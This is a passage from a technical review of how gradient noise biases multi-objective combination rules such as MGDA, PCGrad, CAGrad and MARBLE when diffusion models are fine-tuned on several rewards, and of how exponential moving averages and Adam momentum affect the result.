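When the true gradients are both 1, the two rewards agree, but the model moves at half speed because opposite noise makes the gradients look opposed half of the time. When the true gradients are 1 and 0, the model is at a Pareto-stationary point and should stay there, but on average the noise moves it.

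If the individual estimates are correct on average, we can split the expected direction into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat d] = \sum_k \mathbb{E}[\hat\alpha_k]\, g_k + \sum_k \text{Cov}(\hat\alpha_k, \hat g_k)$$

With true gradients of 1 and 0, the weight on the gradient of 1 should be 0. In the four outcomes it is 0, 0.4, 0.67 and 1, which average 0.52, so the wrong weights contribute an error of +0.52. The covariance contributes −0.27, because the solver tends to give a gradient less weight when noise has made it larger. The net error is 0.25.

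Liu and Vicente saw the same partial cancellation in a numerical test with two four-dimensional gradients. The total bias was smaller than the covariance part alone, and both shrank as the batch grew. The noise in their test was mild, with an SNR of roughly 1,000 or more even for a single sample, by the definition used here.

Computing the weights from one batch and applying them to another removes the covariance but not the error in the weights. In the example, the average direction would then be 0.52, further from zero than before. Zhao and colleagues' training also applies weights from one batch to another whenever it reuses coefficients from an earlier step.

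In this example, for any true gradients $a$ and $b$ between −2 and 2, the average direction is $(a+b)/4$, which is half the plain average of the two. The minimum-norm rule then behaves, on average, like equal weights with half the step size. This suggests that a noisy run settles where $a+b=0$, where the summed reward stops rising. That point is also Pareto-stationary, so in this case the bias changes which compromise the model reaches but does not prevent it from reaching one.

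### The same bias in a large network

A network has millions of parameters, and this changes which part of the bias matters. If the errors are independent and spread over many directions, the covariance part shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of directions and soon becomes negligible. The wrong weights remain. Independent errors in different gradients are almost perpendicular, so they barely affect the inner products between gradients, but they add the full variance $V_k$ to each squared length. The solver therefore minimises approximately

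$$\Big\|\sum_k \alpha_k g_k\Big\|^2 + \sum_k \alpha_k^2\, V_k$$

The extra term penalises uneven weights, and at a low SNR it is much larger than the term that contains the true gradients. Suppose two true gradients point in opposite directions and have lengths 1 and 2. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 cancel them, so the point is Pareto-stationary. With a variance of 100 in each estimate, the solver instead returns weights of about 0.507 and 0.493. The combined gradient then has an average length of 0.48 in the direction of the longer gradient, almost the same as the 0.50 from equal weights.

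Running a separate backward pass for each reward may therefore yield little more than fixed weights if the coefficients are solved for from single noisy batches. When the noise levels differ, the weights are roughly inversely proportional to the variances, which favours the most precisely measured rewards whether or not they most need improvement.

### Weak gradients and scaling to unit length

The solver is also very sensitive to length. For perpendicular gradients, the weights are inversely proportional to squared lengths. If one gradient has length 1 and the other 0.1, the short one gets a weight of 0.99. Both rewards then improve at a rate of 0.0099, whereas equal weights would give 0.5 for the strong reward and 0.005 for the weak one. The minimum-norm rule doubles the progress on the weak reward but loses 98% of the progress on the strong one. *GDOD* (2023) objects that MGDA may miss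 a large gain on one task, even when that gain would not harm the other task, because the gain on the other task limits it.

If one reward's gradient is exactly zero, the unscaled solver gives that reward all the weight, and the update is zero. This makes specialist rewards dangerous, because a batch may contain no useful signal for them.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this by dividing each gradient by its length before solving, then multiplying the combined vector by the average of the original lengths. The gradients of length 1 and 0.1 now each get a weight of 0.5. Multiplying a gradient by a positive number does not change whether a step improves its reward, so the solution still improves every reward when the gradients are exact. Without the scaling, their training run failed, which they attribute to coefficients that mostly reflected differences in scale.

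Scaling gradients to the same length can amplify noise, because a short vector of pure noise becomes as long as a strong signal. Suppose that, after scaling, two rewards have identical gradients of length 1, and a third reward contributes only noise, perpendicular to them and also of length 1. The shortest weighted average gives the noise a weight of 0.5 and splits the other half between the two useful gradients. Equal fixed weights would give the noise a weight of one third.

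To save computation, Zhao and colleagues solve for the coefficients only on some steps and reuse them on the steps in between. They solve with unit-length gradients but apply the reused coefficients to gradients at their natural lengths, which can make the update harm a reward even without noise. For example, two gradients at an angle of 120 degrees each get a weight of 0.5 after scaling. If one is more than twice as long as the other, their unscaled average points against the shorter one, so the update harms that gradient's reward.

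Zhao and colleagues also write that the solver may give a specialist reward a weight near zero when no image in a batch satisfies it, which seems to contradict the example of pure noise. The pull toward the old policy, which every DiffusionNFT gradient contains, may explain this. If all of a reward's advantages are zero, its gradient consists of the pull alone. Suppose four other gradients each have a cosine of $c$ with the pull and are otherwise unrelated. The uninformative reward then gets a weight of exactly zero whenever $c$ is at least 1/3, because the other four together already make enough progress in the pull's direction. An uninformative reward can therefore receive too much weight if its gradient is noise, or none if its gradient is only the pull.

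Shared rollouts also affect the weights, because at a low SNR the unit-length solver's weights depend mostly on the correlations between the rewards' advantages. If three general-purpose rewards have pairwise correlations of 0.6 and two specialist rewards are uncorrelated with all the others, the solver gives each general-purpose reward a weight of 0.14 and each specialist a weight of 0.30. In Zhao and colleagues' run, the coefficient for the preference score HPSv2 stayed below 0.2 for most of training, while the one for GenEval often rose to about 0.3. They suggest that the coefficients partly reflect how hard each reward is to improve. Correlated advantages could produce the same pattern, and the coefficients alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

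### Weights that jump

Combining two nearly identical gradients causes another kind of instability. For example, the shortest weighted average of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) is (1, 0), with equal weights. Changing each gradient by 0.01, to (1.01, 0.1) and (0.99, −0.1), moves the weights to about 0.005 and 0.995. This average then moves by about 0.1, ten times as much as each gradient did.

Huang and Chen (2026) prove in *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* that the effect of gradient error on the direction of the combined update depends on how well separated the gradients are. If they are well separated, the change in direction is at most proportional to the error. In the worst case, it grows with the square root of the error, which is much larger when the error is small. Their method computes the separation at each step (for two gradients, half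 the squared distance between them) and uses fixed weights whenever it falls below a threshold.

The error in the combined direction cannot be large here, because the direction always lies between two vectors that are close together. The jump in the weights matters more if the training program stores the weights and applies them later, when the gradients may be further apart.

### PCGrad and CAGrad

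Other combination rules react to noise in similar ways. PCGrad checks each pair of gradients and, if their inner product is negative, removes from each the component that points against the other. In the formula that Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, this is

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j \qquad\text{if } g_i\cdot g_j < 0$$

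and the update is the average of the results. In the one-dimensional example with two true gradients of 1, PCGrad also has an average direction of 0.5 instead of 1, because opposite signs make both gradients vanish.

CAGrad, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, stays near the average gradient $g_0$. Within a ball around $g_0$ it looks for the direction with the best worst-case improvement:

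$$\max_d\ \min_k\ g_k\cdot d \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d-g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|$$

With $c=0$, CAGrad gives the plain average, and as $c$ goes to infinity it approaches the minimum-norm direction. With $c=0.5$ in the same example, its step is 1.5 without noise and averages 1.0 with noise, so it loses a third of its step, while PCGrad and the minimum-norm rule lose half.

Xiao, Ban and Ji (2023) explain in *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning* that this bias is hard to remove because CAGrad's solution depends on the lengths of gradient vectors, which noise increases. They replace CAGrad's ball constraint with an inner-product term and estimate the products of gradients from two independent batches, since the product of two independent unbiased estimates is unbiased.

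### A toy problem with two parameters

Fernando and colleagues tested these rules on a small problem from the CAGrad paper, which has two parameters and two objectives to minimise. The objectives have steep valleys in one region and form two smooth bowls with different centres elsewhere. The best compromises form a line, the Pareto set, where neither objective can improve without worsening the other. With exact gradients, the minimum-norm rule, PCGrad and CAGrad all reached this set from five starting points, while ordinary gradient descent on the average loss got stuck from two of them.

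Fernando and colleagues added zero-mean Gaussian noise to every gradient and ran each method for 70,000 iterations from three starting points. With these noisy gradients, the minimum-norm rule, PCGrad and CAGrad each missed the Pareto front (the objective values of the Pareto set) from some starting points. The only methods that reached it from all three were the minimum-norm rule with exact gradients and their own method, MoCo, which keeps a running average of each noisy gradient. A second run with five starting points showed the same pattern. They attribute the failures to a biased update direction that does not shrink to zero where it should.

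The experiment shows that noise can make these rules fail, but not that bias is the cause. A running average reduces both the bias and the random variation, and either could push a run off course in a steep valley. Under the same noise, an update with fixed weights has random variation but no added bias, so comparing the methods with it would help separate the two effects.

Fernando and colleagues also measured the bias directly by averaging the direction over ten sets of noisy gradients at each point. On some paths the bias of the noisy minimum-norm rule did not decline, although larger batches reduced it. Averaging over ten sets leaves about a third of the random error, so some of the bias they measured is probably noise.

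### Does a negative cosine mean a real conflict?

The argument for all these rules is that gradients conflict, which researchers usually define as having a negative cosine. But gradients of the same objective can also have a negative cosine if they come from different small batches. *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization* (2024) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 and compared gradients from small portions of the data. Late in training, their cosines approached zero and some fell to about −0.1. On a version of the data with human labelling errors, some reached −0.6. *GRAIN* (2026) split each mini-batch of a single language task into two random groups, and reports that gradients can cancel however the batch is split.

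A rough calculation shows how often noise alone could do this. Suppose two rewards have identical true gradients, the SNR is 0.01, and each gradient is estimated from its own batch. The expected cosine between the estimates is then about 0.01. If the errors are spread evenly over 1,000 directions, the cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.03 across pairs of batches, so it is negative about 38% of the time. With 10,000 directions, it is negative about 16% of the time. A cosine of −0.6 is far too negative to come from errors spread this evenly, which suggests that the classifier's errors with mislabelled data lay along a few directions.

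Noise produces more apparent conflicts when a step counts as conflicted if any pair of gradients has a negative cosine. Hoang and colleagues fine-tuned language models on eight languages and recorded, for each layer, how often this happened for at least one pair of languages. Eight languages form 28 pairs. If noise made each pair's cosine negative just 5% of the time, independently, at least one would be negative in 76% of steps. The measured cosines for Llama-3-8B often fell below zero and varied widely, while those for Qwen3-8B stayed mostly positive.

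When the rewards share rollouts, noise can also hide a real conflict, as in the earlier example, where two opposed rewards had a measured cosine of about 0.58.

It is also unclear whether measured conflict predicts poor results. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs in every epoch of training with equal weights and found that the count did not correlate well with performance. Hoang and colleagues provide some evidence that conflict does matter. In their main experiment, applying the minimum-norm rule, PCGrad or CAGrad separately to blocks of parameters raised average scores on the eight training languages by 0.8 to 1.8 points over ordinary training with balanced data. These gains don't show that the rules help by resolving true conflicts, because the minimum-norm rule, for instance, also changes how much weight each language gets.

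Cosines averaged over many batches are more informative than single cosines. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) simulated pairs of noisy copies of one true gradient and found that their cosine stays clearly positive in high dimensions, while the cosine of unrelated random vectors falls to zero. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) models the cosine between a batch gradient and the true gradient as a function of batch size. The model is accurate when the squared length of the batch gradient varies little, and it matched the measured cosines for both training methods the paper compared.

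We can use the same reasoning to correct for the noise. Compute each reward's gradient on two independent batches, marking the second with a prime. The true cosine is then approximately

$$\cos(g_j,g_k) \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\cos(\hat g_j,\hat g_k')}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\cos(\hat g_j,\hat g_j')\;\mathbb{E}\,\cos(\hat g_k,\hat g_k')}}$$

The denominator measures how closely separate estimates of each reward's gradient agree, and using separate batches avoids the errors that shared rollouts would introduce. The correction needs many batches when the noise is strong. At an SNR of 0.01, the two self-cosines average about 0.01, and if the errors are spread over 1,000 directions, measuring each self-cosine to within 10% takes about 1,000 pairs of batches.

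## How does an exponential moving average smooth the update, and what does it cost?

One batch gives a poor estimate of a reward gradient, and a training run cannot afford a hundred batches per step. The earlier steps have already paid for theirs, though. An exponential moving average (EMA) reuses them by keeping a running value $m$ and blending each new estimate $x_t$ into it:

$$m_t = \rho\, m_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\, x_t$$

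The decay $\rho$ is the fraction of the old average kept at each update. With $\rho = 0.9$, the newest estimate has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on.

### Less noise, more delay

Suppose the estimates have independent errors with the same variance $V$. The variance of the average is then $V$ times the sum of the squared weights. If the true value drifts steadily, the average shows the value it had some steps ago, and the delay equals the average age of the estimates in it:

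$$\text{Var}(m) = \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}\,V, \qquad \text{lag} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\ \text{steps}$$

| Decay | Variance divided by | Lag in steps | Cosine with the true gradient if one batch has an SNR of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 9 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 99 | 0.82 |

A plain average of the last 19 batch estimates has the same variance and lag as an EMA with a decay of 0.9, but it requires storing all 19.

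The last column ignores the error that the lag causes. Suppose the true gradient changes by 1% of its length at every step, always in the same direction. At an SNR of 0.01, the total squared error is smallest with a decay of about 0.984, a lag of 62 steps. At an SNR of 1, the best decay is about 0.93, a lag of 13 steps. The best lag grows roughly with the cube root of the noise variance, so it is about three times as long for a reward with a 25 times lower SNR. The methods below still use a single decay for all rewards.

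An EMA also spreads each error over time without removing it. An estimate enters the average with weight $1-\rho$, which then decays, and its weights over all steps add up to one. If the optimiser moves the parameters along $m$ at every step, each noisy estimate eventually moves them as far as it would have without the average. Errors from different batches cancel over many small steps with or without the EMA. The cosine of 0.40 therefore describes a single step, and the EMA helps much less over a long run of small steps.

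The average matters more when the update is a nonlinear function of the gradient estimates. The minimum-norm solver is nonlinear, so it turns noise in the estimates into a systematic error that later steps do not cancel.

### Reused rollouts

The 19-fold cut in variance assumes that the errors at different steps are independent. Because generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, some training programs take several optimiser steps on the same rollouts, and part of the error then repeats from step to step. If each group of four consecutive steps had exactly the same error, a decay of 0.9 would cut the variance only about 5-fold, averaged over the four steps, and the lag would still be 9 steps.

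In DiffusionNFT only part of the error would repeat, because each step blends the picture with fresh noise at a random noise level. If half of the variance came from the choice of pictures and half from the fresh noise, smoothing would cut the variance about 8-fold. Zheng and colleagues collect 48 groups of 24 pictures before each round of updates and split them into mini-batches. A single pass through that collection uses new pictures at every step, which avoids most of the repeated error.

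### Four things to average

A training program can average each reward's gradient, the balancing coefficients, the combined direction or the parameters themselves. The choice matters. The table shows the average direction of the minimum-norm rule for each option at a decay of 0.9, using the previous section's one-dimensional example with noise of +2 or −2. The values for averaged gradients are based on a normal approximation to the remaining noise.

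| What the program averages | Extra memory for $K$ rewards | True gradients 1 and 1 | True gradients 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Each reward's gradient | $K$ vectors | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| The coefficients | $K$ numbers | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| The combined direction | one vector | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The parameters | one vector | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Correct direction | | 1 | 0 |

Only the average of each reward's gradient brings the direction closer to the correct value in both cases. Averaging the coefficients nearly corrects the direction in the first case but makes it worse in the second.

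### Averaging each reward's gradient

MoCo, the method of Fernando and colleagues, keeps a "tracking variable" $y_k$ for every reward and updates it with the latest gradient estimate $\hat g_k$:

$$y_k \leftarrow \Pi\big(y_k - \beta\,(y_k - \hat g_k)\big)$$

This is an EMA with decay $1-\beta$. The projection $\Pi$ shortens $y_k$ if it grows beyond a fixed maximum length. The coefficients then take one small step towards the minimum-norm solution for the tracked gradients:

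$$\alpha \leftarrow \Pi_\Delta\big(\alpha - \gamma\,(Y^{\top}Y + \kappa I)\,\alpha\big)$$

The columns of $Y$ are the tracked gradients, $\gamma$ is a step size, and $\Pi_\Delta$ maps the coefficients back to non-negative values that sum to one. The parameters move along $Y\alpha$. Because the coefficients take only one step per update, they too change gradually.

The small constant $\kappa$ adds a multiple of $\|\alpha\|^2$ to the quantity being minimised. This guarantees a single solution, so the coefficients cannot jump when two gradients nearly coincide. Gradient noise adds a term of the same form, so $\kappa$ also pulls the coefficients towards equality.

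The amount of bias that tracking removes depends on the decay. In the previous section's example of opposed gradients with lengths 1 and 2, noise moved the first weight from the correct 0.667 to about 0.507. Tracking with a decay of 0.9 reduces the variance from 100 to 5.3 and moves the weight back to 0.577, less than halfway to the correct value. A decay of 0.99 moves it to 0.650, but the average then lags by 99 steps.

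MoCo stores one vector per reward, with one entry for each trainable parameter. For all 2.5 billion parameters of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, five rewards would take 25 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Most fine-tuning runs need far less memory because they train only a small set of added matrices, known as LoRA adapters. The added computation is a bigger burden than the memory, because MoCo needs a separate backward pass for every reward at every step.

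The direction improves the tracked gradients, which were partly computed at older parameters, so it can still conflict with a current gradient that has since changed direction.

### Averaging the coefficients

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Multi-Objective Gradient Manipulation and Beyond*, introduced a cheaper rule called CR-MOGM. It solves for fresh coefficients $\hat\alpha$ on each batch and blends them into a running average, which it applies to the current gradients:

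$$\bar\alpha_t = \rho_t\,\bar\alpha_{t-1} + (1-\rho_t)\,\hat\alpha_t, \qquad \hat d_t = \sum_k \bar\alpha_{t,k}\,\hat g_{t,k}$$

The rule stores only $K$ numbers and works with any method that gives each gradient a weight, including PCGrad and CAGrad. It does not reduce the number of backward passes.

The moving average is meant to weaken the link between the coefficients and the noise in the gradients they multiply. Zhou and colleagues use a two-parameter example to show how much harm that link can do. The two objectives are the squared distances from the points (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and the horizontal parameter must stay between −1 and 1. The best compromises therefore lie on the horizontal axis. Each gradient comes from one of two equally likely noisy versions of its objective. At the point (0, 0.4), the correct minimum-norm step points straight down towards the axis.

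Averaged over the four combinations of noise, the step points up with length 0.25 instead of down with length 0.8, and it makes both objectives worse. The average coefficients are correct at 0.5 each, so the whole error comes from the covariance between coefficients and gradients.

Averaging removes most of that error. The old average does not depend on the current batch, so only the newly added part of the coefficients, with weight $1-\rho$, can be correlated with the current noise. The covariance is therefore multiplied by $1-\rho$. In the example, the average step points downward for any decay above about 0.24, and its length is 0.49 at a decay of 0.7.

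Zhou and colleagues prove a bound with the same factor. When the coefficients are at most one, their two lemmas together limit the length of the covariance term to $K^{3/2}\sigma(1-\rho)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of any reward's estimate. With five rewards, an SNR of 0.01 and a decay of 0.9, this limit is 11 times the length of the true gradient, so the bound is too loose to rule out a wrong direction at that noise level.

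Averaging the coefficients does not correct coefficients that are wrong on average. This explains the 0.49 in the table, because the covariance had been offsetting about half of the error from the wrong weights, and the EMA removes the covariance. In a large network, the wrong weights cause almost all of the bias. In the example with true lengths of 1 and 2, averaged coefficients settle near 0.507 at any decay, whereas averaged gradients move towards 0.667.

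When the coefficients don't depend on the current batch, the average update direction is a weighted average of the true gradients. A step in that direction raises the sum of rewards under the same weights, so it cannot make every reward worse at once.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a decay that starts at zero and rises towards one. With a learning rate that falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, their formula limits the sum of the absolute changes in the coefficients at step $t$ to at most $t^{-3/2}$. After step 100, these changes can therefore add up to no more than about 0.2 over the rest of the run. Zhou and colleagues point out that the method begins as an adaptive one and ends close to fixed weights.

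Yang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Mirror Descent Method for Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization*, compare the two rules and propose a third that has no lag. This rule holds the parameters fixed, runs several inner iterations with a fresh gradient sample in each, and averages the later iterations to get both the direction and the coefficients. Each parameter update therefore needs many gradient samples for every objective, which makes the rule a poor choice when each sample requires generating and scoring images.

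### Averaging the combined direction

The optimiser Adam, which most fine-tuning runs use in some version, already contains an EMA. For a combined direction $\hat d$ it computes, separately for each parameter,

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,\hat d, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,\hat d^{\,2}, \qquad \text{step} \propto \frac{m}{\sqrt v + \epsilon}$$

with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ by default. (Here $v$ is a running average of squared gradients, not a velocity.) This momentum costs no extra memory because Adam stores $m$ and $v$ anyway, however many rewards there are.

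Momentum smooths the direction after the solver has combined the gradients, so any bias in that direction remains. The errors in $m$ shrink over time, but the 0.50 and 0.25 entries in the table do not change.

### Averaging the parameters

DiffusionNFT applies an EMA to the old policy, the model that generates the pictures and anchors the loss. After each round of updates, Zheng and colleagues move it part of the way to the trained network:

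$$\theta_{\text{old}} \leftarrow \rho\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\rho)\,\theta$$

Copying the network outright ($\rho = 0$) gave fast early progress and then collapse, while $\rho = 0.9$ was stable but slow. The chosen schedule starts with a small decay and increases it during training.

In their theory, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the loss is smallest at a fixed distance from the old policy, in the direction that improves the reward. If the network reached that point in every round, a decay of 0.9 would slow the old policy to a tenth of that distance per round.

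This average requires storing one extra copy of the trainable parameters. The variance formula does not apply to it, because successive versions of the network are nearly identical rather than independent. The average also does not change the solver's bias. It mainly keeps the anchor and the source of the pictures from changing abruptly. Zheng and colleagues output the trained network at the end, not the average.

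### MARBLE step by step

Zhao and colleagues average the coefficients and combine this with a way of avoiding most of the backward passes. Their method, MARBLE, repeats a cycle of $N = 10$ training steps. The first step of the cycle refreshes the coefficients:

1. Generate images, score each with all five rewards, and compute a separate advantage $A_k$ for each reward.
2. Run one backward pass per reward to get the gradients $g_k$, and divide each by its length to get unit vectors $e_k$.
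3. Solve the minimum-norm problem for the unit vectors, which gives fresh coefficients $\alpha^*$.
4. Move the parameters along $\sum_k \alpha^*_k e_k$, multiplied by the average length of the five original gradients. Add a separate term that keeps the model close to the pre-trained one.
5. Update the running average, $\bar\alpha \leftarrow 0.7\,\bar\alpha + 0.3\,\alpha^*$.

On each of the other nine steps, the program generates new images, computes one blended advantage $\bar A = \sum_k \bar\alpha_k A_k$ for each image, and runs one backward pass using these advantages. Unlike the reward gradients, which determine what improves, the separate term controls how far the model may move, so it stays outside the solver.

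A full solve at every step would take six backward passes, one for each reward and one for the separate term. Zhao and colleagues count that the cycle lowers the average number of backward passes to 1.5 times that of training with a single reward. Training with the cycle runs at 0.97 times the speed of the summed-score version. Memory rises from 59 to 67 gigabytes per processor, whether or not the program reuses the coefficients.

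The blended advantage works because of the equivalence described in the first section, which Zhao and colleagues call Proposition 1. Their proof uses two facts about the DiffusionNFT loss $\ell_k$ for reward $k$. Its two squared errors, $L^{+}$ and $L^{-}$, do not depend on the reward, and the weight $r_k$ between them is a constant plus a multiple of the advantage. For coefficients that sum to one, this gives

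$$\sum_k \alpha_k \nabla \ell_k = \Big(\sum_k \alpha_k r_k\Big)\nabla L^{+} + \Big(1-\sum_k \alpha_k r_k\Big)\nabla L^{-}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k r_k = \frac12 + \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k A_k}{2A_{\max}}$$

The second equation is the formula for $r$ with the blended advantage in place of $A_k$, so the right-hand side of the first equation is the gradient of a single loss. For example, with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2, an image with advantages of 1.34 and −0.45 has weights $r_k$ of 0.634 and 0.455, and their weighted average is 0.598. The blended advantage is 0.98, which gives the same value.

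Smoothing does not change the result because the average of two sets of coefficients that each sum to one also sums to one. The plain policy gradient has the same property because it is proportional to the advantage. GRPO's clipping removes this property because whether clipping stops the gradient depends on the sign of the advantage.

Reusing coefficients in this way predates MARBLE. *PSMGD* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2024) solves the minimum-norm problem every $R$ steps, blends the result into a running average, and applies the average until the next solve. Xu, Ju and colleagues noticed that the coefficients change little over short stretches of training. The coefficients settled within five iterations on a small two-objective test problem, and varied little around a stable average in multi-task deep learning. Zhao and colleagues, however, saw coefficients from single batches fluctuate considerably.

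Shared rollouts could explain why the coefficients fluctuate. When the SNR is low, they depend mostly on the correlations between the rewards' advantages, and a correlation measured on 100 independent images varies by about 0.1 from batch to batch.

Unlike PSMGD, MARBLE scales the gradients to unit length before solving, and on the refresh step it applies the fresh coefficients instead of the smoothed ones. One step in ten therefore gets no smoothing from the coefficient average.

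A decay of 0.7 divides the variance of the coefficients by 5.7 and makes them lag by 2.3 refreshes, or 23 training steps. The program then reuses the result for nine more steps, which adds five steps of lag on average, so the coefficients in a typical reused step are about 28 steps old.

### Does an uninformative reward get a near-zero coefficient?

Zhao and colleagues smooth the coefficients because the solver may give a specialist reward a coefficient near zero when no image in a batch satisfies it. Without smoothing, the reward would then have almost no effect for the next nine steps, even if later images satisfied it.

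With two rewards this cannot happen. When both gradients have unit length and a cosine of $c$, the closed-form solution gives

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{(e_2 - e_1)\cdot e_2}{\|e_1-e_2\|^2} = \frac{1-c}{2-2c} = \frac12$$

The coefficients are always equal, whatever the noise, and smoothing them changes nothing.

With three or more rewards, the solver gives reward $k$ a zero coefficient only if $e_k\cdot d \ge \|d\|^2$, where $d$ is the shortest combination of the others. This means the other rewards' update must already improve reward $k$ at least as fast as it improves the rewards with positive weights. For example, if three unit gradients lie in a plane at angles of 0, 40 and 100 degrees, the solver gives the outer two a weight of 0.5 each and the middle one zero, although the middle gradient may be informative. A unit step along the combined direction still improves the middle reward fastest,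 at a rate of 0.98 against 0.64 for the other two.

A gradient of pure noise is nearly perpendicular to $d$, so it fails this condition and gets too much weight rather than none. Zhao and colleagues' account fits the other case from the previous section, where a reward's gradient consists only of the pull towards the old policy. The reward then gets no credit on later steps when some images do succeed. This happens only if the trained network has moved away from the old policy, as it usually has when the old policy follows slowly.

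Smoothing reduces the immediate effect of either mistake. If a reward has an average coefficient of 0.2 and one refresh gives it zero, the smoothed value falls to 0.14 instead of 0. The shortfall then shrinks gradually, from 0.06 in the first window to 0.042 in the second and 0.029 in the third. Over all windows it adds up to 0.2, the same amount the unsmoothed method loses in one window.

Averaging therefore cannot raise a reward's total weight over the run. It can prevent nine consecutive steps in which a reward has no influence, and steady the update while the other rewards take over its share. This could matter if a model quickly loses an ability that no reward is maintaining. Zhao and colleagues plot only the smoothed coefficients, so the plot does not show how often a newly computed coefficient came close to zero.

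They also mention a second problem, which does not depend on uninformative rewards. When they solved for the coefficients at every step, the images developed visible artefacts late in training even though the average scores rose.

### When old coefficients work against a reward

A minimum-norm direction raises every reward only if its coefficients fit the current gradients. For example, the gradients $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$ have a cosine of −0.6. The exact coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5, which give the direction (0.2, 0.4). Its inner product with each gradient is 0.2, so both rewards rise.

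Suppose the program still has coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2 from an earlier stage. These would have been correct for unscaled, perpendicular gradients with the second twice as long as the first. The direction becomes (0.68, 0.16). Its inner product with $g_1$ is 0.68 and its inner product with $g_2$ is −0.28 (a cosine of −0.40), so the first reward rises faster than before and the second falls.

For these gradients, any first coefficient between 0.375 and 0.625 improves both rewards. This range narrows as the conflict grows, down to the single value 0.5 when the gradients are exactly opposed. Stale coefficients are therefore most likely to harm one of the rewards when the conflict is strongest.

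Smoothing prolongs the harm from stale coefficients. Suppose the gradients change just after a refresh, and every later solve returns 0.5 for the first coefficient. Without smoothing, the stale coefficients harm the second reward for nine steps, until the next refresh. With a decay of 0.7, the first coefficient goes from 0.8 to 0.71, 0.647 and 0.603 over three refreshes, and only the last value is safe. The second reward falls on 27 of the first 29 steps. With a decay of 0.9, the first coefficient takes nine refreshes to return to the safe range.

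This example assumes exact gradients. When each batch is mostly noise, part of the apparent change in the gradients is also noise, which the average is meant to smooth out.

Zhao and colleagues found no conflicts in the five batches they measured, but this finding applies only to the freshly solved direction, which MARBLE uses on one step in ten. The other nine steps reuse smoothed coefficients and have no such guarantee.

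### How momentum can undo a conflict-free direction

Even a newly computed direction that helps every reward passes through the optimiser before it reaches the parameters. Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026, *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods*) analysed what Adam does to such a direction in physics-informed networks, which learn to solve a differential equation by reducing separate losses for the equation, its boundary conditions and its initial conditions.

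The analysis starts from ConFIG, a rule that scales the gradients to unit length and finds a direction with the same cosine to all of them. When all of MARBLE's fresh coefficients are positive, its direction also has the same cosine with every gradient, so the two rules agree. MARBLE passes its direction to AdamW, a variant of Adam, and the analysis should carry over.

Adam can distort the direction in two ways. The first is momentum. With the default setting, only 10% of the new average comes from the current direction. In the example above, suppose the momentum still equals the stale direction (0.68, 0.16) when the solver starts to return the correct (0.2, 0.4). After one step the momentum is (0.632, 0.184), and its inner product with $g_2$ is still −0.23. The update keeps lowering the second reward until the ninth step.

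The second way can happen even without earlier bad directions. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, which changes the direction. If the second parameter's gradients are usually four times as large as the first's, the correct direction (0.2, 0.4) becomes proportional to (0.2, 0.1). The inner product of (0.2, 0.1) with $g_2$ is −0.04, so the second reward falls. In this example, the second reward falls for any ratio above about 2.7.

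Hattler and colleagues' remedy, Cautious ConFIG, compares the signs of Adam's step and the fresh ConFIG direction for each parameter. Where the signs differ, it sets that parameter's step to zero. It then enlarges the remaining entries to keep the total size of the step about the same.

They prove that this never lowers the cosine between the step and the fresh direction. It does not guarantee that every loss improves, although the measured cosines with the individual gradients did rise. Requiring the step's signs to match those of each gradient would guarantee this. But if each gradient's sign matched by chance half of the time, only one parameter in 32 would move with five objectives.

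On three equations, with ten random seeds each, the mean error was lower than with ordinary Adam and ConFIG:

| Mean squared error | Burgers (×10⁻⁴) | Schrödinger (×10⁻⁴) | Kovasznay (×10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam alone | 12.9 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Adam and ConFIG | 8.4 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Cautious ConFIG | 5.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

These averages imply reductions of 30 to 35%, while Hattler and colleagues summarise the gain as 19 to 28%. Each gap is about two standard errors, so the evidence for any single equation is moderate, but all three gaps are in the same direction.

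A comparison with RMSProp also favours momentum. RMSProp scales its steps much as Adam does but has no momentum, so the signs of its steps always agree with the current ConFIG direction. On the Burgers equation its error was 202, against 8.4 for Adam with ConFIG. Averaging past directions helped much more than agreeing with the current one, even though the average sometimes conflicted with the current gradients.

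The remedy may work less well for reward gradients than for physics problems, because it treats the fresh gradient as more reliable than the momentum. At an SNR of 0.01, the sign of a single parameter's fresh gradient is correct only about 54% of the time. If the errors are normally distributed and spread evenly, a mask based on those signs removes about a third of the momentum's entries almost at random. This brings back some of the noise that momentum had averaged out, and the cosine between the step and the true gradient falls from 0.40 to roughly 0.33.

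## Does smoothing help in experiments?

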